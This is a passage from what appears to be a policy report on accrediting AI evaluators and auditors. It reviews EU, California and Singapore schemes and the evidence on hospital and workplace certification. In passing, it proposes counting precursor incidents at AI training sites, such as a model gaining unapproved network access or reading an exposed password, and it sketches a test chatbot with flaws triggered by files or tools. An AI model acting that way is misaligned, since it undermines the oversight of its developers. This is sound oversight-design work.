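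*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1, version 1, updated in December 2025), written by Conrad Stosz and colleagues for the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses this problem. One condition is that evaluators get "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The named authors include people from METR and Transluce, two research organisations that evaluate models themselves. They know from experience what developers withhold and have good reason to ask for more access. They have less reason to write a strict test for evaluators, and the title refers to conditions for evaluations rather than such a test.

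AEF-1 is a standard, not an accreditation, so on its own it leaves developers and evaluators to judge whether they have met it. Outsiders find that difficult to check. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to examine a set of evaluation projects, but the contracts were confidential, so it had to infer how much access and independence each evaluator had from whatever signs were visible. It also found that the standard, which was written for outside evaluations of developers' systems, fitted some of the cases imperfectly.

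Good access does not make a method sound, either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1 alongside American guidance that addresses soundness directly, on validating laboratory methods for medicines and on methods for analysing nuclear accidents. Some guidance on method now exists for AI too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises third-party evaluators on automated tests in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The guidance does not cover experts probing a model by hand, which much of the work on dangerous capabilities also involves.

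The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) makes developers responsible for finding qualified outside evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory whose model may pose a "systemic risk", such as helping with a large cyberattack, must arrange for independent and "adequately qualified" outsiders to evaluate the model, in addition to its own evaluations. In substance, "adequately qualified" evaluators know the risk in question, have the skill and experience to evaluate models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

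The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The second exception is realistic because qualified teams are scarce, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators leads to less checking.

The Code does not set up a register or an accreditor, so the developer initially decides whether an evaluator is qualified. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can question the decision. A developer with doubts about its own model would have some reason to prefer a merely adequate evaluator, and accreditation would at least give the AI Office a standard for judging that choice.

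The Code also requires developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. What counts as appropriate may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor AEF-1 spells out when an evaluator needs which kind of access, and they suggest matching the Code's three phrases to three levels:

1. Best practice would mean that evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, with little background information.
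2. The state of the art would add a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about it.
3. More innovative access would open up the model completely, so that evaluators could inspect its internal activity and retrain it, with comprehensive information.

This is the researchers' interpretation and has no official force, but it shows how loose the Code's wording is. Two developers could both claim to give appropriate access even if one let evaluators see far more than the other.

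### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a status for AI auditors called "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will grant this status. By 1 January 2028 the agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

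An applicant must describe its qualifications, show how it meets the criteria, list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether the auditor can assess risks and choose suitable measures for them, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses. These abilities concern an AI system or model "in operation", a phrase that does not obviously cover a model still in training.

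The rule on payment is more specific than the others. An auditor may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but may not agree to terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. This prohibits a bonus for a clean report, but doesn't address the auditor's interest in being hired again.

The agency's procedures for suspension or termination must take account of six matters:

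- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity belongs on the list because auditors may handle unreleased models and details of how to defeat a developer's safeguards. The agency decides how serious a lapse must be, and the law does not specify how long a designation lasts.

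Designated auditors must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation. They must summarise their standards and methods and describe any relevant changes in their governance, their funding or the information in their application. They do not have to disclose what their audits found, so the state could receive every annual report without learning whether any designated auditor had caught a serious problem.

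The whole arrangement is voluntary, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* acknowledges. Nobody has to hire a designated auditor, or have an audit at all, in order to develop or sell AI in California. (Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).)

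The main incentive applies in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant to the case but not conclusive. The developer could cite the audit to argue that it took reasonable care, and the injured person could reply that the audit was shallow or that the developer ignored it. This compromise is sensible, because automatic protection would encourage companies to seek the easiest audit. On its face, however, the clause depends on which standard the auditor followed, not on whether the auditor was designated. A developer might therefore get the same benefit from an undesignated auditor, which weakens the reason to seek designation.

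AB 1405, which Newsom also signed, is compulsory but requires less proof of skill. By 1 January 2029 the same agency must set up a public register of AI auditors. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying an annual fee and providing specified information. Auditors must show their registration number in their advertising and give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

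An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the enacted version mentions a ban only on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It also describes a general ban on auditing a company if the auditor has an interest that could reasonably impair its objectivity. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these duties if they meet certain conditions, and their own licensing board would investigate complaints against them.

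The digest does not describe any test of an auditor's competence, though clients could use the register to find out who an auditor is and where to complain. The register may also leave out many evaluators. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a team that only tests whether a model can help design a weapon might not have to register.

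According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom also appointed a group of experts to answer two questions by November 2026: whether to make the developers of the most powerful models host evaluators inside their companies, and whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. The second question matters more for accreditation, because SB 813 tells the agency to choose auditors without saying what a good audit contains.

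Evaluators hosted by a developer would have much better access, but the benefit would depend on the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access, the handling of secrets, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluators. It also suggests rotating evaluators so they do not become too familiar with the company, and warns that they would be less credible if the developer had too much control over their notes.

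### A proposal for tiers and specialities

Nearly all these schemes leave open how to recognise a team that is good at one thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tiered accreditation programme with "specialty endorsements" and ways to hold auditors to account. An evaluator might hold a basic accreditation and an endorsement for assessing cyberattack risks, but none for biological weapons.

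The case for endorsements is strong because few teams have every skill they might need. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, and his colleagues call for expertise in areas from cybersecurity to mental health. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors subcontract or form consortia to cover skills they lack.

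They want audits to cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor would need to interview staff and read the minutes of meetings as well as run tests. ISO/IEC 17025 was written for laboratories and would cover only part of that work, so an accreditation programme would have to borrow from the rules for auditors too. (The proposal grades each audit by how much confidence it justifies, and also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation.)

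The paper says that the "AI evaluation ecosystem" should set up the programme, which could mean in practice that the first applicants also write the rules. The paper's authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which might apply. The paper acknowledges this risk and names high standards as a condition of success, so that audits do not become a "checkbox exercise". The accreditation proposal is still only a design, and its value would depend on how hard the tests for each tier were.

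### Which schemes look at actual work?

| Scheme | Who is assessed | On what | By whom | For how long | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 in Singapore | Testing laboratories | Named tests, staff, methods, records and checks | The national accreditation council | Four years, with surveillance visits | Suspension or withdrawal, listed publicly |
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Firms that test generative AI applications | Particular testing services, finances, capacity and standing | AI Verify Foundation | 12 months | No suspension rule in the published criteria; the firm must reapply each year |
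| CREST Security Testing of AI | Security-testing firms | Expertise, methods, controls and evidence | CREST | Not given in Tarre's account | Not given in Tarre's account |
| AEF-1 | Individual evaluations | Operating conditions, such as access | The parties themselves, unless they bring in an outsider | Each evaluation | No accreditation to lose |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom a developer chooses | Expertise, experience and security | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Each evaluation | The developer must look for another evaluator |
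| SB 813 | AI auditors who volunteer | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | California's Government Operations Agency | Not set in the law | Suspension or termination |
| AB 1405 | Anyone selling a covered AI audit | Registration details and conduct | The same agency | Annual fee | Removal from the register and possible referral to the attorney general |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Frontier AI auditors | Tiers and specialities | A programme that does not yet exist | Undecided | Loss of accreditation |

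ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation is the most direct check on actual work, because assessors watch people carry out tests and can compare their results with known answers.

AI Verify Foundation says the first five firms in the Singapore programme "demonstrated technical competency" in the services for which it accredited them. Its criteria include clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings, and CREST also examines the evidence behind a firm's conclusions. An assessor can learn a good deal about testers by closely reading a real report they wrote, but applicants who can choose which reports to submit will choose their best. Neither scheme's public description mentions watching a test or giving applicants a system with a known flaw, and the foundation says documentation is central to its assessment.

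SB 813 requires applicants to submit documents but not to give a demonstration. The agency can still add that requirement, since it has until 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405 relies on signed statements, complaints and information that auditors supply. AEF-1 and the European code can improve an evaluation by getting the team better access or more time, but neither includes a practical test of the team.

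An assessor could give application testers a practical test by building a customer-service chatbot with ten known flaws, some obvious and some that appear only when the chatbot reads a particular file or uses a particular tool. Each applicant would get three days with it, and the assessor would count the flaws found and the false alarms. A firm that ran only stock prompts, as Leung describes, would probably catch the obvious flaws and miss the rest, even if its manual and its staff's CVs looked as good as other applicants'.

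## Are accredited hospitals and certified workplaces safer?

Certified workplaces in the United States have fewer injuries than comparable uncertified ones, and certification itself seems to cause part of the difference. The evidence on hospitals is much less clear, even though American surgeons began accrediting them about a century ago. Some studies link accreditation to fewer deaths or infections, and others find no link. The only randomised trial dropped deaths and infections as outcome measures partway through.

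Like the hospital evidence, the workplace evidence bears mainly on certifying AI training sites.

### The KwaZulu-Natal trial

In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired an accreditor, COHSASA, to work with its public hospitals. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003) studied the programme in a randomised trial, *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*. They randomly selected 20 of the province's 53 acute public hospitals, with a fixed number from each of four size bands. Ten entered the programme immediately and ten waited about two years. Chance decided which hospitals went first, so safer hospitals could not select themselves into the accredited group.

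COHSASA's facilitators helped each hospital measure itself against about 6,000 criteria, covering areas from operating theatres to housekeeping, and then coached the staff in fixing the problems they found. A separate team of surveyors then judged the result. To be accredited, a hospital had to meet at least 80% of the criteria in every service, as well as a list of critical criteria.

Compliance rose from 48% of the criteria to 78% in the programme hospitals and stayed at 43% in the waiting hospitals. On the 424 critical criteria that applied to every hospital, the programme group rose from 38% to 76% and the waiting group from 37% to 38%. The trial's abstract gives these critical-criteria figures as the average for all the standards. Only one hospital had earned full accreditation by the end of the study, so the trial mostly shows what happens when a hospital works towards accreditation.

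COHSASA's surveyors produced those scores using COHSASA's criteria. Salmon and colleagues also sent their own assistants to measure eight other things, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Indicator | Programme hospitals, first and second visit | Waiting hospitals, first and second visit | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' opinion of the hospital's care | 59.3 to 60.8 | 60.8 to 56.5 | +5.7 |
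| Patient satisfaction | 86.9 to 91.5 | 87.0 to 90.1 | +1.5 |
| Patients' education about their medicines | 42.9 to 43.1 | 41.5 to 40.0 | +1.7 |
| Finding medical records | 85.4 to 77.5 | 79.4 to 68.4 | +3.1 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47.1 to 49.1 | 48.6 to 44.9 | +5.7 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | 70.2 to 72.7 | 65.2 to 69.6 | −1.9 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | 66.0 to 81.8 | 45.6 to 49.6 | +11.8 |
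| Sanitation | 59.7 to 62.8 | 50.2 to 55.7 | −2.4 |

Only the nurses' opinions changed by a statistically significant amount, partly because opinions got worse in the waiting hospitals. Even this result is weak, because if the programme had no effect and the eight indicators were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test.

Medical records are the most telling case. A hospital is unlikely to score well on standards for patient care without rules about what goes into a patient's file. Yet at the second visit, the average file still lacked about four of the nine admission items and four of the six discharge items that the researchers looked for, with little difference between the groups. This looks like decoupling, though it may simply take longer to change how every doctor fills in a form than to write the rule.

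The trial was also unlikely to detect modest improvements. The researchers calculated that three hospitals in each group could detect a rise of about 25 points in compliance, and they raised the number to ten to include every size band. They based that calculation on compliance scores, not the eight indicators. The 12-point gain in the labelling of medicines may well be real, but with so few hospitals a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

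The timing was a bigger problem. Developing the indicators took so long that the assistants first visited the programme hospitals about ten months after COHSASA's opening survey. They returned only eight months later. Any improvement in the first ten months therefore counted as part of the baseline. At the first visit, the programme hospitals were already 20 points ahead on labelling and nearly 10 points ahead on sanitation. Those leads may have been due to chance in the random assignment, or to early gains that could not be attributed to the programme.

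None of the eight indicators measures harm to patients. The researchers had planned to count newborn deaths and infected surgical wounds, but they dropped both measures after the first round. Hospitals recorded newborn deaths in different ways, and some recorded the same baby as both dead and transferred to another hospital. Only nine hospitals performed surgery regularly, and many of their files did not mention infections. These were sensible reasons, but the committee that dropped the measures included COHSASA, which had also helped to choose the indicators.

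Brubakk, Vist and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*, rated the trial at high risk of bias because measures were dropped, the accreditor had helped choose them, the follow-up was shortened and the largest hospital did not finish. The rise in compliance is too large for these problems to explain, but whether patients were any safer is still unknown.

The coaching also limits how far the trial's results apply to AI developers. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from advising the companies they certify, so an AI certifier could not run COHSASA's programme. If the coaching produced most of the improvement, a developer that was only inspected would improve less.

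### Many reviews, one trial

*Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) found 33 earlier reviews of the evidence. Sixteen reported on safety, and most of those were inconclusive. The more favourable ones described fewer falls, infections and complications after surgery.

There is less evidence than the number of reviews suggests. Fourteen of the 33 included the same randomised trial. It was almost certainly the one in KwaZulu-Natal, because Brubakk and colleagues found no other when they searched the literature up to July 2014. The three earlier reviews they examined had also included that trial but reached different conclusions, largely because they differed in what other studies they included. One, which included 26 studies of many designs, concluded that accreditation improves the process of care. Another, which included two studies, drew no firm conclusion.

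*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) collected 76 studies from 22 countries. It found consistent links between accreditation and both shorter hospital stays and better scores on how care is delivered. It found no link with readmission within 30 days. The studies contradicted one another on deaths and infections.

A simple count would favour accreditation. Of the 20 adequate studies of patients' clinical outcomes, 15 found a benefit, five found no effect and none found overall harm. But many of those results concerned length of stay, and a patient can go home sooner without having been any safer. The studies that linked accreditation to fewer deaths all came from one American and one Danish programme. Some of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards and hospitals that did not, which leaves plenty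 of room for a selection effect, since a well-run hospital will probably be good at both compliance and medicine. (The research team also included somebody from Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditation board, which has an interest in the answer.)

Lam and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared deaths and readmissions among older patients at accredited hospitals with those at hospitals reviewed by state inspectors instead. They found small differences or none. This helps in judging whether private accreditors do better than state inspectors. But because both groups of hospitals had been inspected, the study cannot show what inspection achieves where there was none before, as is the case at most AI training sites.

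Some of the more encouraging hospital results concern one narrow harm, medication errors. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies of the most widely used international programme. At one Chinese teaching hospital, nurses' mistakes in giving medicines fell from 143 in the first half of 2012 to 64 in the first half of 2014, as the hospital prepared for and went through accreditation. At an Indian hospital, medication errors fell by 58% in two years. A Saudi study that tracked 12 measures over nearly five years found improvements in nine, including infections caught in hospital and pressure ulcers.

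Accreditation could plausibly produce these results. If a standard requires nurses to check the patient's name and the dose, they do so more often, and fewer patients get the wrong drug. But Vuohijoki and colleagues excluded any study that included unaccredited hospitals, so readers can't tell from their review what happened over the same years at hospitals that did not seek accreditation. Only four of the 14 studies took measurements at regular intervals, which at least allows researchers to check whether a figure was already improving. Three of those four came from one research group, which also found that compliance slipped after the surveyors left.

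### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best evidence that certification prevents harm comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard published in 1999 that ISO 45001 has since replaced. A company that follows it identifies the hazards its workers face, assesses the risks, puts controls in place and checks whether they work. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it sets requirements for the management system and leaves much of the detail to the company. It does not set a maximum number of injuries.

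Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, obtained confidential records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and linked them to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury figures for individual workplaces. This let them separate two questions that a simple comparison would have combined.

They first asked which workplaces seek certification, and found that these had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. This is a selection effect.

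Viswanathan and colleagues used propensity score matching to estimate the effect of certification itself. They used what they knew about each workplace to estimate how likely it was to become certified, then compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to do so. They also compared how injuries changed over time in each group.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that injuries fell from 100 to 72 a year at a group of certified factories and from 100 to 90 at matched uncertified ones. Injuries at the certified factories would probably have fallen to 90 without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is 18 fewer injuries a year, or 20% of 90.

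Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that total cases of injury and illness in the real workplaces also fell by 20%. Cases serious enough that the worker was moved to another job or given restricted duties fell by 24%. The similarity is reassuring, because if certified companies had merely stopped recording cuts and bruises, the total would probably have fallen further than the more serious cases, which are harder to hide.

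The main doubt is that something unmeasured may have changed at about the same time as certification. Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can measure, and comparing changes accounts only for differences that stay constant. For example, a new manager who cares about safety might replace a factory's old machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. The estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines. The figures also depend on employers' own injury records, and certification may change how carefully they keep them. For both reasons, 20% is a good estimate rather than a settled fact.

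A buyer who prefers certified suppliers benefits from both the selection effect and the treatment effect, because the buyer only wants a safe supplier and does not care how it became safe. But a government that made certification compulsory would lose the selection effect, since every company would have a certificate. It would have to rely on the treatment effect, which might be smaller among companies that never wanted to take part.

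### Two sets of Iranian companies

Some small studies from Iran seem to point the other way. Ghahramani and Summala (2015), in *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury*, followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in the province of West Azerbaijan from 1999 to 2009. The six companies recorded 998 injuries in about 15,800 person-years of work. (The abstract says person-months, but the yearly headcounts add up to years.)

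Injuries fell sharply at only one of the three certified companies, from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees a year before certification to 4.9 afterwards. But the rate there had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, a year before the company got its certificate. Preparation for the audit may have caused some of that early fall, or the company may have been improving anyway. At the other two certified companies the average barely changed, from 4.1 to 3.8 in one and from 3.1 to 3.2 in the second. When Ghahramani and Summala analysed all six companies together, they found no significant effect of certification.

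This does not contradict the American estimate, because six companies are too few to test it. Converted into ratios, the main model's results put the number of injuries after certification anywhere from just over a fifth of the number before to about seven times that number. That range includes both a 20% fall and a large rise. Ghahramani and Summala also suspected that departments did not report every injury to the safety office, and that some companies may have deliberately left injuries out, especially after they were certified.

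*Diagnosis of poor safety culture as a major shortcoming in OHSAS 18001-certified companies* (Ghahramani, 2016) reports a 2011 study of what three certified and three uncertified companies did in practice. These were almost certainly the same six companies, because the province, range of products and years of certification all match. Ghahramani read their documents, walked through their workplaces and interviewed managers and workers. On a general checklist of safety practices, the certified companies scored 42% to 54% and the uncertified ones 10% to 18%.

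The certified companies were clearly ahead, but on a separate checklist based on the standard, they scored highest on documentation and lowest on identifying hazards and deciding how to control them. Their written procedures required them to assess the risks of every job, including unusual ones, but they had not done so. Two of the three had no permit system, which requires someone to check that a dangerous job is safe before it starts. Workers still did many tasks in their traditional way. Ghahramani is a senior OHSAS 18001 auditor, so he knew what to look for, but he did all the scoring and would have known which companies were certified.

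Mohammadfam, Kamalinia and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems*, also compared three certified companies with three uncertified ones, using a different set of companies that designed and built power, oil and gas facilities. The certified companies did better on most of 43 criteria, but many of the criteria counted activities that a safety management system naturally generates, such as meetings, audits, brochures and posters. The two groups did not differ clearly in how much workers took part in safety activities, or in whether the company encouraged them to help assess risks.

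Both sets of certified companies had better practices on paper and, to some extent, in the workplace. The finding that certified companies had no fewer injuries comes from only one set. Neither study of practices followed the companies from before certification, so the companies that applied may already have been better. More research would be easy to justify, since over 370,000 workplaces held ISO 45001 certificates by 2021 (*The consequences of ISO 45001*).

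### Why the workplace evidence is clearer

Researchers can test whether certified workplaces are safer partly because workplace injuries are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, they need roughly 350 injuries in the uncertified group and 280 in an equally large certified group. This assumes that injuries happen independently, and more are needed if they cluster. A factory with 500 workers and three injuries per 100 workers a year has 15 injuries annually, so a one-year study would need about 24 factories in each group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has data on far more workplaces than that.

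Workplace injuries are also more directly linked to the standard than hospital deaths are. OHSAS 18001 requires a company to identify whatever might injure its workers and act on it, and a measure such as putting a guard on a saw directly reduces injuries. Hospital accreditation covers laboratories, kitchens, records, management and much else, and whether a patient survives depends heavily on how ill she was when she arrived. An improvement in care might therefore not show up in death rates. This may be why hospital studies show more promising results for wrong doses than for deaths, although the studies of wrong doses also tend to have weaker designs.

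Measuring safety also depends on comparable records. American employers have to record injuries under common rules, so the figures are roughly comparable across workplaces, even if some injuries go unrecorded. In KwaZulu-Natal, researchers could not get comparable figures even for newborn deaths, which should be among the easiest events for a hospital to record.

Finally, the hospital researchers had less to work with: one small trial that began measuring late, and many studies that lacked a good comparison group. If someone had the records to compare hundreds of hospitals before and after accreditation with similar uninspected hospitals, the results might look more like those for workplaces. The present evidence doesn't show that hospital accreditation fails, only that a large health system can spend decades on it without collecting the data needed to find out whether it works.

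### Rare and severe harms

A study of serious AI incidents could realistically detect only a very large benefit from certification, because most of the harms that people fear from advanced AI are rare and some have never happened. Suppose that 100 uncertified training sites each have one serious incident every 20 years, or about five a year in total, and are compared with 100 certified sites. If certification prevented 20% of incidents, researchers would need about 70 years of data to detect the effect reliably, and the technology would have changed greatly by then. If it prevented 80%, they could expect to detect the effect in about three years.

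Using the 20% figure from American workplaces to fill the gap would be risky, because ordinary injuries and disasters often have different causes. A chemical plant can reduce falls and burns without noticing that a pressure vessel is about to fail. Ghahramani and Summala cite earlier research which found that a safety rating scheme in South African mines did not reduce the death rate. They also mention an explosion at an Esso plant as a severe accident that a safety management system did not prevent. Single accidents cannot show that such systems are useless, because nobody sees the explosions they prevent. The mining research is more worrying because it measured the death rate.

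There are two well-known theories about whether management can prevent this kind of accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning there is little slack between steps. Stricter rules may not help, because the people writing them often did not foresee the dangerous situations. High reliability theory holds that organisations can prevent such accidents if they make safety a priority, design their processes carefully and stay alert.

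*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 American manufacturers with OHSAS 18001 certificates. Safety improved more after certification than would otherwise have been expected, and the gains were larger in more complex and tightly coupled companies. Sales growth, productivity and profits also improved, which counts against the idea that companies improve safety by sacrificing output.

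This is mildly encouraging for AI, because training a frontier model is complex. But Lo and colleagues had to use rough measures of complexity and coupling, such as a company's research spending and inventory. A sample of 211 manufacturers would also include few, if any, disasters of the kind Perrow had in mind. The result suggests that certification can improve everyday safety at complex companies, but it largely doesn't address his argument about catastrophes.

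A better approach for AI is to count smaller failures that might lead to serious ones. At a training site, these could include a model gaining network access that nobody approved, an unanswered alarm, or a password left where a model could read it. If an uncertified site had 20 such failures a year, one year of data from 18 sites in each group could be enough to detect a 20% reduction. The sites would have to agree on definitions beforehand and start counting before the certifier arrived, which would avoid the problem that spoiled the baseline in KwaZulu-Natal. They should also use automatic logs where they can, rather than rely on staff to report their own mistakes.

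Even good counts of small failures would miss some dangers. A site might halve its network errors and still train a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. Researchers would therefore have to investigate serious incidents and check whether the failures they had counted were among the causes.

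## Does accreditation change what leaders do and how staff are trained, and does the change last?

Well-led hospitals get better accreditation scores, but the evidence does not show that accreditation improved their leadership. The clearest example of changed training is the American nuclear industry, where accreditation changed how plants design their courses, though nobody can separate its effect on safety from that of other reforms in the same years. How long changes last depends on what researchers measure. Two hospitals in Abu Dhabi kept up their improved record-keeping for years after inspections. Across the United States, hospital deaths fell slightly during inspection weeks, then returned to their usual level.

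### Do good leaders produce good scores?

*Health service accreditation as a predictor of clinical and organisational performance* (Braithwaite, Greenfield and colleagues, 2010) compared the accreditation scores of 19 Australian health organisations with what independent researchers saw there. The researchers observed each organisation for an average of 45 hours and spoke to 989 staff in all. They looked at who held power, how those people handled problems and whether staff respected them.

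Panels of three experts then read the field notes and ranked the organisations. One panel judged leadership, and others judged culture, general atmosphere and patient involvement. None of the experts knew how the accreditor had scored the organisations.

The rankings for leadership and culture each had a correlation of 0.62 with the accreditation scores, where 1 means that two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among the 16 organisations that supplied clinical performance data, the correlation was 0.45, and a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in 12. The sample is too small to conclude that accreditation scores reflect leadership but not care. The true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8 for leadership, and from just below zero to almost 0.8 for clinical performance.

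Braithwaite and colleagues could not tell whether good leadership raises accreditation scores or accreditation improves leadership. A capable chief executive might earn a good score by running the hospital well and preparing thoroughly for the accreditation visit, or the visit might push a weak chief executive to set clear responsibilities for the first time. The researchers had no measure of leadership from before accreditation and no unaccredited organisations for comparison, since almost every Australian hospital takes part.

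The first explanation needs fewer assumptions. Organisations with better leaders also had better clinical results (a correlation of 0.51), as we would expect if good leaders run good hospitals and good hospitals pass inspections. The two sides were also judging some of the same things, because the accreditor's 43 criteria include planning, delegation and risk management. The study is therefore better evidence that surveyors can recognise good management than that they cause it. Several of the researchers worked for the accreditor, so the blinding is especially valuable.

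Leaders' actions before a visit can give more direct evidence. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) describes a private hospital in Abu Dhabi that Joint Commission International, an American accreditor, surveyed in December 2009. A hospital that fails this accreditor's standard on surgical safety fails the whole survey. In July 2009 the hospital adopted the accreditor's protocol for preventing operations on the wrong patient or body part, after studying how its existing process could go wrong. In September it started a project to reduce medication errors. The timing suggests the survey influenced these decisions, although the hospital already regarded surgical safety as a priority.

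Leaders can also respond by improving the paperwork. *The association between experience of hospital accreditation and nurses' perception* (Kwan, Seo and Lee, 2021) cites an earlier interview study in which preparing for accreditation made documentation one of managers' new priorities.

### What surveys of staff can show

Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that affect safety, such as whether a junior nurse feels able to question a surgeon. Researchers in Brazil, Jordan and South Korea measured it with versions of the same questionnaire, in which staff say how far they agree with statements such as "Patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done".

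The Brazilian study is by far the largest and the only one that followed hospitals over time. *Association between hospital accreditation and healthcare providers' perceptions of patient safety culture* (de Oliveira Lima, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 259,268 responses from 71 hospitals in one private network between 2014 and 2022. At accredited hospitals, scores rose on 11 of the questionnaire's 12 topics. At unaccredited hospitals, none rose significantly, and the score for how often staff report incidents fell.

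Over the whole period, however, the two groups had almost the same scores. For example, 77.4% of answers about management's support for safety were positive at accredited hospitals and 77.2% at the others. Both findings can be true if the accredited hospitals started lower and finished higher.

The difference in trends calls for caution. Only 16 hospitals remained unaccredited throughout, so an improvement among them would have been harder to detect. The researchers also reported a separate trend for each group and did not directly test whether the trends differed. Hospitals chose whether to seek accreditation, and the keener ones may have made better use of the audits, checklists and easier incident reporting that the network introduced at all its hospitals during the same years.

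About 55% of staff at accredited hospitals said they had reported an incident in the past year, compared with 46% at unaccredited ones. More reporting would normally be a good sign, since a hospital cannot fix problems it doesn't know about.

The Jordanian survey doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Oweidat, Atiyeh and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of hospital accreditation on nurses’ perceptions of patient safety culture*, surveyed 395 nurses at three accredited and three unaccredited hospitals. Their abstract reports no significant difference, but their results section reports one, with average scores of 50.3 and 49.2. Nurses at accredited hospitals were more positive about handovers (90% against 77%) but less positive about management's support for safety (70% against 82%). With only three hospitals in each group, one unusual hospital could produce any of these differences.

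Kwan and colleagues studied the same number of hospitals but chose them more carefully, pairing accredited and unaccredited hospitals of similar size in the same city. Among 310 nurses, those with experience of accreditation had a slightly better overall view of safety. They report a gap of about 2 points on a scale from 4 to 20, which they calculated by multiplying a coefficient of 0.097 by 20. But coefficients of this kind are normally in standard deviations, not fractions of the scale, which would make the gap only about half a point.

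The true link could be somewhat stronger, because Kwan and colleagues compared nurses who had similar opinions of their working environment and management. If accreditation works by making managers more supportive, that comparison leaves out part of its effect.

Surveys are a good way to detect fear of punishment, which rarely appears in an organisation's records. Only 41% of the Brazilian answers and 23% of the Korean ones suggested that staff could make a mistake without being punished. But answers can change while conduct stays the same, because preparing for accreditation also teaches staff which answers sound right. Preparation could also make staff more critical, so that scores fall while safety improves.

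### How American nuclear plants accredit their training

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found serious faults in the operators' training and called for accredited training institutions. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to write standards and inspect one another's plants. INPO later began managing the accreditation of their training as well.

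The accreditors start with the job rather than the course. Plants use a method called the systems approach to training, which federal rules describe in five steps:

1. Analyse the job and the tasks it involves.
2. Work out what a trained person should be able to do.
3. Design and teach the course around those objectives.
4. Test whether trainees have mastered them.
5. Check how people perform back at work, and revise the course accordingly.

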